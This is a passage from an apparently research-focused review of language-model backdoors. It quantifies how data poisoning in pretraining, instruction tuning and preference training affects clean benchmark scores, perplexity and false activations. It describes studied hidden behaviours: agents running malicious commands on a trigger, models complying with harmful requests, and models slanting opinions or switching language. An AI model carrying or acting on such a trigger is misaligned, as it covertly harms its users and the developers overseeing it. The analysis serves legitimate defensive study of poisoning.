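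For these models, theory gives a better estimate of the harm to clean performance than the experiment does. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula predicts that losing that much clean text would add less than 0.0000001 nats per token to the loss. The smallest seed variation measured above, 0.0002 nats, is more than 2,000 times as large. A measurable drop in performance would have to come from something the formula leaves out, such as interference between the hidden and normal behaviour, which these 72 runs did not test.

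### Benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues say they found no significant differences in benchmark scores for their poisoned models, but their table lists only the unpoisoned ones, so readers can't see how large the differences were. The listed scores suggest that the comparison had little power, because the unpoisoned models did little or no better than guessing on half of the eight benchmarks. They scored 21% to 25% on ARC-Challenge and 18% to 22% on OpenBookQA, which are four-option science tests, and 50% to 55% on WinoGrande and 53% to 61% on BoolQ, which have two options per question.

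The Pythia experiment gives a much more closely matched comparison. Pythia's developers had released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so Souly and colleagues could resume the original run near its end. They took the model after 142,000 clean steps, trained it for five steps on batches in which every sample was poisoned, and finished with 995 clean steps. The original Pythia spent the same last 1,000 steps on clean text. The two models therefore share more than 99% of their training, which removes most of the random variation between separate runs. The scores are percentages:

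| Benchmark | Original model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 32.9 | 32.6 | −0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 68.5 | 68.7 | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 68.8 | 69.1 | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 23.0 | 22.0 | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 75.8 | 75.6 | −0.2 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 91.1 | 91.7 | +0.6 |
| WinoGrande | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49.6 | 49.7 | +0.1 |

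The average difference is −0.04 points. The largest drop is on LogiQA, where both models score around chance. On ARC-Challenge and PIQA, the backdoored model answered three or four fewer questions correctly out of more than a thousand. Any lasting effect of this backdoor on these abilities was very small.

This result covers only lasting damage, though. The 995 clean steps contained about 2 billion tokens, some 200 times as much text as the poisoned batches. The model therefore had time to recover from any damage done by the five poisoned steps before it was tested, and the scores don't show how bad that damage was at first. The backdoor also weakened during the clean steps. The poison was mild as well. In each sample of 2,048 tokens, the researchers had inserted the trigger and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, so most of the text was still ordinary English that the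 model could learn from.

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, with poison spread throughout pretraining. They trained models with Alibaba's open Qwen3 design on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, which carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent run a malicious command.

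Each model size had 12 poisoned models, which combined two types of trigger with two styles of poisoned document and used three seeds per combination, but only one clean model. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter poisoned models averaged 58.5% over HellaSwag, the two ARC sets, PIQA and WinoGrande, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. At the other sizes, the poisoned and clean averages were also within one point of each other.

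Averaging over 12 runs removes most of the seed noise from the poisoned score, but the clean score still has all of it. The clean models in the *Metadata Conditioning* experiment differed by up to 0.2 points in average score. The slight advantage of the poisoned models is therefore not evidence that poisoning improves scores, and the comparison could easily have missed a loss of a few tenths of a point.

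The average also includes many models in which the backdoor hardly worked, so it is a fair test of what 0.1% poison does to a model but a poor test of what a working backdoor does. Half of the poisoned models had learned from sample conversations. At 4 billion parameters, the finished agents in this half issued the malicious command for at most 3.2% of triggered prompts on average, even with 32 attempts at each prompt. Documents that described the rule in ordinary prose were far more effective, with rates of 92.7% for one trigger and 10.5% for the other.

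The test of the finished agents is better in this respect, because it covers only the models with the prose documents. The agents had to turn 300 plain-English requests into shell commands:

| 4-billion-parameter agents | Poisoned models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the command correct | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| Whole command correct | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The differences are about eight requests in favour of the poisoned models and one in favour of the clean model. With 300 requests, a score near 65% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the poison probably didn't improve anything. For the same reason, the test could not rule out a loss of two or three points. Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability test on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor, which is a fair conclusion for a test of this size.

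### A possible small loss in *Winter Soldier*

Bouaziz and colleagues had a more benign purpose, which was to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone had trained a model on it. The owner invents a secret prompt and a secret reply, neither of which appears in the data. An optimisation program searches for token sequences such that training on them changes a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and reply would. These sequences are gibberish to a reader. After training, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret reply are among the model's most likely predictions.

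The researchers trained models of three sizes on 5 or 10 billion tokens. For each size they published the scores of one clean model and three poisoned ones, with secret replies of 1, 5 and 10 tokens. They report no significant difference. Averaging the three poisoned models and subtracting the clean score gives these differences, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | 135M | 360M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
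| ARC-Easy | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| HellaSwag | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| PIQA | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| OpenBookQA | +0.1 | −1.9 | +0.2 |
| MMLU | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |

The average difference across the whole table is −0.05 points, effectively zero. But the models scored at chance on MMLU (about 24% to 26%) and close to chance on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. On the three tests where they clearly beat chance (ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA), eight of the nine differences are negative and the average is −0.3 points.

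Poisoning could have lowered these scores, but the evidence is weak. All the differences in a column depend on the same clean model, so one lucky clean run could make several of them negative. It would not be very surprising if all three clean runs were lucky. Choosing three tests after seeing the results also makes a pattern easier to find.

The loss of clean text is unlikely to explain a 0.3-point drop in accuracy. At 0.005% poison and 5 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts an added loss of about 0.00001 nats per token, which is far too small. But the formula assumes that the model learns nothing from the poison. This poison was found by searching for sequences that push the parameters in a chosen direction, so it might do more harm per token than ordinary gibberish. A few more clean runs at each size would show whether the pattern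 is real, and at 135 million parameters a run took only eight GPU-hours.

### Inputs that resemble the trigger

A backdoor seems most likely to cause trouble on inputs that resemble the trigger, but standard benchmarks contain neither the trigger nor anything like it. The mixture bound allows an ideal learner's loss to rise a lot on text containing the trigger and almost not at all elsewhere. A real model may not confine the increase so precisely.

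Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from three points in the original training run and trained each on up to ten fully poisoned batches. The models still answered ordinary English prompts in English, but near-trigger accuracy fell because some prompts with a phrase similar to the trigger now produced German too. This is technically a cost on clean inputs, since those prompts don't contain the trigger, but very few users would ever encounter it.

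Near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100% when the researchers continued training the last checkpoint on clean text, while the backdoor faded much more slowly. They point out that this favours an attacker whose poison comes early in training, because the later clean text makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to find. In other runs they mixed poisoned and clean samples in the same batch, and the backdoors they examined were precise from the start. A model that sees only poisoned samples for several steps may learn too broad a rule, which clean text then corrects. Poison scattered thinly over a web-sized dataset would rarely fill a batch, so the fall in near-trigger accuracy may be mostly due to the experimental design.

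Hu and colleagues ran a similar check on their agents. One of their triggers was a rare string inside a block of background text, such as an excerpt from a log file. When they replaced the string with a neutral identifier, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples, or about 19 out of 32,000. With 32 attempts per prompt, up to 1% of the prompts produced the command at least once. On the 300 ordinary shell requests, the poisoned agents never issued the command after any of the later training stages, and the clean models never issued it at all.

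A false activation rate of 0.06% wouldn't change any benchmark score. It could still matter to an attacker, because a developer who sees an agent try to run a malicious command even once has good reason to investigate. If a backdoor's behaviour is conspicuous, rare false activations may be easier to notice than a small general loss of quality.

### Held-out perplexity

The masked diffusion models that Cao and colleagues studied start from a sequence of blanks, called masks, and fill them in over many steps, in any order rather than from left to right. To train such a model, researchers hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the network predict them from the visible tokens on both sides.

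This method gives only a lower bound on the probability of a text, so the perplexity calculated from it is an upper bound on the true perplexity. This upper bound isn't comparable with the perplexity of an ordinary model, but it can be used to compare clean and poisoned diffusion models with the same design and vocabulary.

Cao and colleagues trained models with 139 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They installed backdoors by plain data poisoning and by a method they call ShadowMask, which also changes the training procedure. ShadowMask uses the trigger word as the mask in poisoned samples, so the network learns to turn it into the attacker's text. This requires control over training, so it is a stronger attack than planting text on the web. The table gives held-out perplexity after pretraining for two trigger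 words, at the lowest and highest poison rates.

| Text and trigger | Clean model | ShadowMask, 0.1% → 2.5% poison | Data poisoning, 0.1% → 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, "scooted" | 5.61 | 5.93 → 6.07 | 6.57 → 6.84 |
| WikiText-103, "smirked" | 5.61 | 6.07 → 6.07 | 6.10 → 6.10 |
| OpenWebText, "scooted" | 6.42 | 7.12 → 7.14 | 7.14 → 7.17 |
| OpenWebText, "smirked" | 6.42 | 7.12 → 7.48 | 7.14 → 7.13 |

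The poisoned models have perplexities 6% to 22% higher than the clean models, but they also trained for fewer steps. The poisoned models ran for 75,000 steps, while the clean models ran for 100,000 on WikiText-103 and 200,000 on OpenWebText. The gap therefore combines the effect of the poison with the effect of stopping earlier. If the poison alone caused it, the effect would be hundreds of times what the Chinchilla formula predicts for 0.1% poison in a large run.

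Comparing poisoned models with each other avoids this problem, because they all trained for the same number of steps. With 25 times as much poison, perplexity changed by less than 0.5% in five of the table's eight comparisons and rose by 2% to 5% in the other three. If the poison caused most of the damage, the increases should have been far larger.

Even those rises may be partly noise. With "scooted" on OpenWebText, the perplexity of the ShadowMask models rose from 7.16 at 0.5% poison to 7.69 at 1%, then fell to 7.14 at 2.5%. It would not have fallen if more poison steadily raised perplexity. The high figures for data poisoning with "scooted" on WikiText-103 are also suspicious. At 1% poison the perplexity was 6.69, but it was between 6.09 and 6.12 when the researchers repeated the experiment with four other target texts. Changing the target text in 1% of the samples can hardly explain a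 gap of nearly 10%.

A second experiment gives a clearer picture. The researchers took a clean model after 75,000 steps and trained it for up to 25,000 more on poisoned text, updating about 45% of its parameters. All the models with a given trigger and text thus had the same starting point. These are the results for "smirked" on WikiText-103:

| Poison | ShadowMask: attack success | ShadowMask: held-out perplexity | Data poisoning: attack success | Data poisoning: held-out perplexity |
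|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34% | 5.67 | 1% | 5.70 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 5.67 | 37% | 5.71 |
| 1% | 100% | 5.67 | 78% | 5.72 |
| 2.5% | 98% | 5.67 | 91% | 5.72 |

With data poisoning, the backdoor went from almost never working to working nine times out of ten, while perplexity rose by 0.02, or 0.35%. With ShadowMask, perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places. Among the pretraining studies, this is the most direct evidence that a backdoor can become much stronger with almost no increase in held-out perplexity. No model was trained without poison, so the table can't show whether the first 0.1% raised perplexity.

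The other fine-tuning results are less consistent. On OpenWebText, the models with the trigger "scooted" had perplexities of 5.70 to 5.83, about a tenth lower than the clean model's, while data poisoning with "smirked" gave 7.43 to 7.53. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved a model that much, so some other difference between the runs, or an error in the tables, probably explains these figures.

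Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a much larger diffusion model that answers questions, and this time they compared it with a model fine-tuned on clean data. A judge model accepted 85.3% of the clean model's answers to 256 ordinary prompts and 82.0% of the backdoored model's. The average grade, out of 5, fell from 4.43 to 4.36. The difference in accepted answers is about eight prompts, roughly one standard error for an unpaired comparison, so it could be a small effect of the backdoor or chance.

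For ordinary left-to-right models, none of the four other studies published the held-out perplexity of a poisoned model alongside that of a clean one. This is surprising, because calculating perplexity takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints, covering seven poisoning settings, five model sizes and three stages of training. Anyone with these and the matching unpoisoned models could make the comparison.

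Comparing one poisoned model with one clean twin couldn't confirm a 0.0001-nat increase in loss, but it could put a useful upper limit on the increase. If the loss varied between seeds by 0.0027 nats, as in the OpenEuroLLM runs, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.0075 nats either side of the measured difference. If the two models had the same loss, that interval would rule out a rise in perplexity of more than about 0.75%.

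## Experiments that poison instruction-tuning data

Poison makes up 1% to about 20% of the data in fine-tuning experiments, a much larger share than in pretraining experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's scores, often by more than the poison does.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally and to comply when a trigger followed the request. For a capability test they picked one poisoned model at random. It had trained on 1,000 examples: 100 poisoned ones, 100 harmful requests with refusals and 800 ordinary instructions. The backdoor worked well, with an attack success rate of 96% and near-trigger accuracy of 93%. They compared this model with the original and with a model that had trained on 1,000 examples without poison, using 100 questions from each test. The figures are percentages:

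| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA, correct | 76 | 58 | 69 |
| XSTest, refused | 6 | 29 | 39 |

XSTest consists of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, so a lower refusal rate is better.

Over the three capability tests, the original model averages 85%, the clean fine-tuned model 50% and the poisoned model 66%. The backdoor seems to lower the average by 19 points compared with the original model, but raise it by 16 points compared with the clean fine-tuned model. Souly and colleagues conclude that the two fine-tuned models perform similarly, but their scores differ by 11 to 25 points.

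Some of that gap may be chance. The difference on ARC-Easy is almost four standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison, but the other three differences are below two. With only one model of each kind, differences in training seed could also explain some of the gap.

Scores fell after fine-tuning partly because the fine-tuned models often failed to answer with a letter. This might also explain part of the gap between the two fine-tuned models, if the poisoned one gave a letter more often. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options would have avoided this problem.

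The poisoned model's more varied training data may also have helped. The general recipe of Souly and colleagues uses as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a clean dataset that followed it would contain no refusals and would differ from the poisoned dataset in 200 examples rather than 100. It would then be puzzling that the clean model refused so many harmless questions. A closer match would keep the 100 refusals and replace only the 100 poisoned examples.

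### Benchmark scores of twelve poisoned models

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested more models at a lower poison rate. They fine-tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The trigger was a task instead of a string. For example, when a user asked for a poem with a given title, the model was supposed to include the year 1997 or the word "Guatemala", but behave normally on all other tasks.

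Sun and colleagues distinguish this attack from a backdoor because the user's request needs no special pattern. The hidden behaviour still depends on a condition, though, and requests for any other task serve as clean inputs. In the most favourable set-up for each model, the attack success rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models.

They then ran the original and poisoned models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, which gives 36 comparisons. The average absolute change was 1.0 point. The largest was 3.4 points, and it was an improvement. An absolute average doesn't show the direction of the changes, and random variation alone would make it positive. With the signs kept, the changes are:

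| Benchmark | Models with a lower score after poisoning | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9 of 12 | −0.4 |
| HellaSwag | 7 of 12 | −0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 of 12 | +0.9 |
| All three | 19 of 36 comparisons | +0.1 |

The overall average is almost zero, but it combines a small fall on MMLU with a rise on ARC-Challenge. If the 12 models are treated as independent, the fall on MMLU is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so it may be real.

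The poison may not have caused the 0.4-point change in MMLU. Sun and colleagues say that a successful attack should leave a model's output about as good as that of a model trained on clean data alone, but their benchmark table compares each poisoned model with the original. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary examples could easily change MMLU by that much. It could also have raised some scores and so hidden harm from the poison. The results do show that a developer who compared the model's benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning would see little reason for suspicion.

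### The training method and the learning rate

Sun and colleagues trained most of the *PoisonForge* models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. They also tried full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, on three of the models. The backdoor's average attack success rate was 4.7% with full fine-tuning, compared with 43.1% with LoRA.

The fully fine-tuned models also did slightly better on the benchmarks. Over nine comparisons with the original models, their scores rose by 0.4 points on average, while those of the LoRA models fell by 0.5. The working backdoors in the LoRA models may not have caused this gap, because the two methods differed in other ways. For example, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, was ten times higher for LoRA. Sun and colleagues think that full fine-tuning dilutes the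 poison by spreading its effect over all the parameters, but the lower learning rate may also have weakened it.

An experiment by De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, gives an idea of how much the learning rate can matter. They studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher", usually a larger model. Their teacher replied in French when the trigger appeared, and the student learned from it on ordinary English instructions. They varied the student's training:

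| Student's training | Learning rate | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000005 | 28% | 61% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 64% | 61% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 76% | 54% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 77% | 40% |
| LoRA | 0.00002 | 67% | 60% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 81% | 59% |

In the first four rows, the student's MMLU score is 21 points lower with a stronger backdoor. The last LoRA student had the strongest backdoor of all but scored 59%, so the high learning rate in full fine-tuning probably caused most of the drop, and it also strengthened the backdoor. Studies that compare strong and weak backdoors need to hold the training settings fixed, or they may attribute damage from the settings to the backdoor.

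### A large drop on TruthfulQA

De Muri and colleagues also tested the teachers, and their results include one of the largest apparent clean costs in the fine-tuning literature. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one of two hidden behaviours, either complying with harmful requests or replying in French. For each behaviour they trained four models with different trigger words. The scores are percentages:

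| Model | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 82 | 55 |
| Complies with harmful requests (four models) | 65–66 | 83 | 45–47 |
| Replies in French (four models) | 65–66 | 82 | 55–58 |

De Muri and colleagues conclude that the backdoored models would remain attractive to users. That is reasonable for MMLU and ARC, but the first group lost 8 to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For a test of this size, that drop is roughly three to four standard errors. All four models show it, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

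The difference in benchmark results between the two sets of models could come from the hidden behaviour or from the other training data. The models that learned to comply with harmful requests were trained on thousands of harmful answers, thousands of refusals and 15,000 instructions with answers written by people. The French-speaking models were trained on 40,000 ordinary instructions from a different dataset and 10,000 poisoned ones. The benchmark tables include no model fine-tuned only on the clean part of either dataset, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Without such a model, the fall of 2 to 3 points on MMLU is also hard to interpret. It was about the same for both hidden behaviours, so fine-tuning in general may have caused it.

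Some evidence comes from models that other researchers had backdoored. De Muri and colleagues tested five Llama 2 models from the *BackdoorLLM* project, which also comply with harmful requests when triggered, and a sixth that they had backdoored by their own method:

| Llama 2 model | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 74 | 47 | n/a |
| Five *BackdoorLLM* models | 45–46 | 71–72 | 46–47 | 10–37% |
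| Model of De Muri and colleagues | 46 | 77 | 37 | 96% |

The *BackdoorLLM* models kept their TruthfulQA scores, so learning to comply with harmful requests on a trigger does not always lower those scores. But their backdoors worked much less often in this test. The drop in the last row could come from a more reliable backdoor or from the different training data. Fine-tuning another model on the same refusals and ordinary instructions, without the poison, would help show which.

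The full drop in TruthfulQA score also carried over through distillation. A clean Llama 2 chat model distilled from the last model in the table, using ordinary instructions, scored 36% on TruthfulQA, compared with 47% to 49% for students of the five *BackdoorLLM* models. The backdoor was much weaker in the student than in the teacher, with an attack success rate of 25%.

### Hidden behaviour without the trigger

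A benchmark score can stay the same while the hidden behaviour occasionally appears in ordinary replies. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each poisoned model 500 prompts from 50 other tasks and measured the share of replies that contained the planted item, which they call the spillover rate. It averaged 0.47%, ranged from 0.16% to 1.38% for individual models, and reached 6.6% in the worst single set-up.

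The original models never mentioned the planted items on these tasks, so Sun and colleagues attribute all of the spillover to the poison. This assumes that clean fine-tuning would have left the rate of mentions at zero. In half the set-ups, any item from a category counted, such as any year from 1970 to 2025, and a change in writing style unrelated to the poison could produce a few such items.

False activation is more noticeable when the hidden behaviour is a refusal. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues trained 20 models to refuse requests that contained a trigger, using five attacks on each of four chat models. Without the trigger, the backdoored models refused 0% to 3.5% of prompts, compared with at most 0.3% for the original models. Users might well notice a chatbot that refused 3.5% of ordinary requests. When the hidden behaviour was a slanted opinion, it appeared on 0.1% to 6.1% of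 clean prompts.

The measured rate of compliance with harmful requests depends heavily on the test. In the *BackdoorLLM* test described earlier, the rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat without the trigger rose from 21% to between 27% and 38%. De Muri and colleagues tested models from the same project on 300 requests from another collection, using a language model as the judge, and found rates of 3% to 5%, compared with about 1% for the original model. Both tests show an increase, but a backdoored model's rate means little without the original model's rate on the same test.

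A backdoored model can be safer than a clean one on inputs without the trigger. One backdoored Llama 3 teacher complied with only 3% of untriggered harmful requests, compared with 10% for the clean teacher, probably because the poisoned training set included refusals. The backdoored Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 4% of untriggered harmful requests, but its student complied with 45%. De Muri and colleagues regard that student as unsafe even without the trigger. Their table has no student of a clean Qwen teacher, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from distillation alone.

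### Text quality and the early attacks

Several attacks from 2023 still serve as test cases. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues (2023) needed only about 100 poisoned examples to give arbitrary phrases a negative meaning for T5, an early language model. Two other attacks targeted free text. AutoPoison (Shu and colleagues, 2023) biased a model's replies towards a consumer brand. Virtual Prompt Injection (Yan and colleagues, 2023) slanted a model's responses on a topic, or made it add a line that prints "pwned!" to its code. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not show whether such attacks make a model's ordinary writing worse.

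Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, measured this with MT-Bench. They were testing defences on models backdoored by AutoPoison, Virtual Prompt Injection and a third method, Chat Backdoor. They used only the first turn of each conversation, because most of the models could follow instructions but were not built for chat. One of the defences was further fine-tuning on clean data:

| Attack and model | Attack success rate, before → after clean fine-tuning | MT-Bench, before → after |
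|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection (slanted opinion), Alpaca-7B | 35% → 26% | 5.08 → 5.08 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection (added code), Alpaca-7B | 45% → 38% | 5.02 → 4.97 |
| AutoPoison, Alpaca-2-7B | 20% → 0% | 6.10 → 6.15 |
| Chat Backdoor (single turn), Alpaca-2-7B | 77% → 12% | 5.81 → 5.79 |
| Chat Backdoor (several turns), Vicuna-7B | 65% → 76% | 6.31 → 6.24 |

The scores before the defence don't show how much the backdoors reduced performance, because the comparison includes no models trained without poisoned data. Differences between the rows don't show this either, because the models had different starting points and training data.

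In the third and fourth rows, clean fine-tuning removed all or most of the backdoor, but the MT-Bench scores changed by at most 0.05. If a working backdoor greatly reduced a model's ability to write good replies, removing it might have improved the scores.

This is only weak evidence that the backdoors did little harm to performance. Fine-tuning could have done some harm that cancelled a gain, and earlier damage might remain after the hidden behaviour goes away. The test is also small, with 80 replies from the first turns of MT-Bench. If the grades had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of a model's average would be 0.22, and a change of one or two tenths of a point would be impossible to detect.

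### Poisoned data that raise benchmark scores

An attacker may want more than an unchanged score. Developers look for training data that improve their results, so a poisoned dataset is more likely to spread if it does. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built datasets of this kind and fine-tuned two small open models on them with LoRA. In the simplest version of the attack, the benchmark itself stays clean and only the training data contain poison:

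| Benchmark | Share of poison | Qwen2.5-3B, baseline → poisoned | Gemma 3 4B, baseline → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5% | 61.3% → 63.6% | 55.5% → 59.1% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 10% | 56.5% → 73.8% | 52.0% → 72.6% |
| FalseReject (answering harmless requests on sensitive topics) | 2% | 53.0% → 90.3% | 50.2% → 86.6% |

Scores rose in all six cases, and attack success rates were between 92% and 100%. The poison did not necessarily cause the gains, because 90% to 98% of the training data were clean and much of that clean data prepared the model for the benchmark being tested. For MMLU and TweetEval, the baseline is the chat model before this training. For FalseReject, the baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same total number of examples, but all of its examples were general, while 1,300 of the poisoned model's were about sensitive topics. No baseline was trained on the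 same benchmark-related data without the poison.

Wu and colleagues also varied the share of poison for the Qwen model, which partly makes up for this. On all three benchmarks, more poison meant a smaller gain. The poison therefore seems to have reduced performance, but the benefit of the clean examples hid this in a before-and-after comparison. However, the dataset size was fixed, so each additional poisoned example replaced a clean one. The smaller gains could come from training on fewer clean examples rather than from interference by the backdoor.

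The MMLU experiment also shows that when a backdoor's trigger is common in ordinary input, its measured effect on a benchmark can depend heavily on how the test is formatted. The trigger was a change in the option labels from "A." to "(A)", which made the model choose the first option whatever the question. Wu and colleagues measured the gain with the "A." labels. Both styles are common, though, and a developer who happened to use parentheses would see a score close to 25%, the same as guessing.

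In the other versions of the attack, the developer trains on the benchmark's test questions or on paraphrases of them, or the attacker plants the same hint in the training and test data. Scores rose by 15 to 53 points, and some models scored 100%. These scores don't measure how much the backdoor hurts clean performance, because the models had already seen the questions or could use the hint. In a separate experiment with preference training, scores also rose, but the attack success rate was at most 30%.

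Each result comes from a single training run, so small gains, such as the 2.3 points on MMLU, could partly reflect the random seed. The hidden behaviours were also very simple: always choosing the first option, always labelling texts about AI as negative, or always refusing requests on two topics. After fine-tuning, the models predicted the poisoned responses with much lower loss than the clean ones. On TweetEval and FalseReject, practically every poisoned response had a lower loss than every clean one. A fixed response is easy to learn, and a more complex hidden behaviour could reduce a model's performance more.

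## Experiments that poison preference data

Poisoned preference data can distort how a model ranks ordinary responses. It can also make the model's own replies worse without distorting that ranking. Several of the studies below tested for only one of these effects, and only some compared the poisoned model with one trained on clean preferences.

### How preference training works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the pairs of chosen and rejected responses to train a reward model, which gives a score $r(p,x)$ to a response $x$ to a prompt $p$. For a chosen response $x_c$ and a rejected one $x_r$, the reward model's loss is

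$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(p,x_c) - r(p,x_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher. The language model then writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to raise the scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

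Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(x_c \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_c \mid p)} - \ln\frac{\pi(x_r \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_r \mid p)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the starting model. The bracket measures how far training has widened the gap between the two responses. Only the gap matters, so the loss can fall even while both responses become less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. With a small $\beta$, the gap has to grow much larger before the loss levels off.

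In RLHF, poisoned preference data could lower the reward model's accuracy on clean pairs or make the final model's replies to clean prompts less helpful. DPO trains no separate reward model, so only the final model can be tested for these effects.

### Reward models stay accurate on clean pairs

*BadGPT* (2023) described a reward model backdoored through manipulated preference data, and *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) tested trigger words and sentences in reward models. Both appeared earlier in the year than Rando and Tramèr's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), so the claim in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) that Rando and Tramèr's attack was the first poisoning attack to exploit RLHF needs some qualification.

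Rando and Tramèr simulated a dishonest annotator who prefers the harmful response whenever a prompt contains the trigger. They trained reward models from Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 42,500 pairs, and tested each one on about 2,200 pairs with and without the trigger. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the safe response got the higher score:

| Poisoned pairs | 7B, clean | 7B, triggered | 13B, clean | 13B, triggered |
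|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

At a 10% poisoning rate, the 7B model almost exactly reversed its choices on triggered pairs. Its accuracy on them was close to 25.9%, which is what a perfect reversal of 74.1% would give. On clean pairs, it was no less accurate than the clean model.

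On average, the poisoned 7B models scored 1.2 points higher than the clean one, and the poisoned 13B models scored 0.7 points lower. The standard error of a single score is about 0.9 points, and each column has only one clean model. The clean 7B model probably scored a little low by chance, since it also scored below all 11 models that Rando and Tramèr poisoned in other ways, for example by choosing only prompts about murder. The table therefore shows no sign that poisoning lowers scores, and it makes a drop of more than two or three points unlikely.

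### Harmless replies that are no use

The trigger worked reliably in the final chat model, after PPO, only once about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, ten times the share that had badly disrupted the reward model. To check the chat models' ordinary behaviour, Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to score replies to 224 prompts without the trigger. The average score stayed about as high as the share of poisoned pairs rose.

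However, that score measures harmlessness, and an empty reply can be harmless. Rando and Tramèr published sample replies to eight randomly chosen harmful requests. Without the trigger, 15 of the 16 replies from the two chat models with 10% poison consisted only of an ellipsis.

The clean models were hardly better. Ten of their 16 replies were "Sorry, what?" or a close variant, and two were blank. Rando and Tramèr attribute such failures to the brittleness of RLHF, and they had trained the models in this stage only on harmlessness data. The 10% poison may have made the replies worse, because the models with 5% poison still answered in short sentences. But both models with 10% poison learned from a 7B reward model, probably the same one, so a quirk of that reward model could explain both collapses. Ordinary requests for help would have tested the models' usefulness much better than these prompts.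 Rando and Tramèr also trained for helpfulness in one side experiment, but they reported only the effect on the backdoor.

### Stealth under DPO

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly using DPO. It also ran DPO on clean data with the same settings for every model, providing the matched baseline that most fine-tuning studies lack. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt.

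They tried two types of attack. In content injection, the triggered model mentions a particular name or subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In alignment deterioration, it becomes worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. For both, they calculated a stealth score, which compares the poisoned model with the clean one when the trigger is absent:

$$\text{stealth} = 1 - |f_{\text{no trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}|$$

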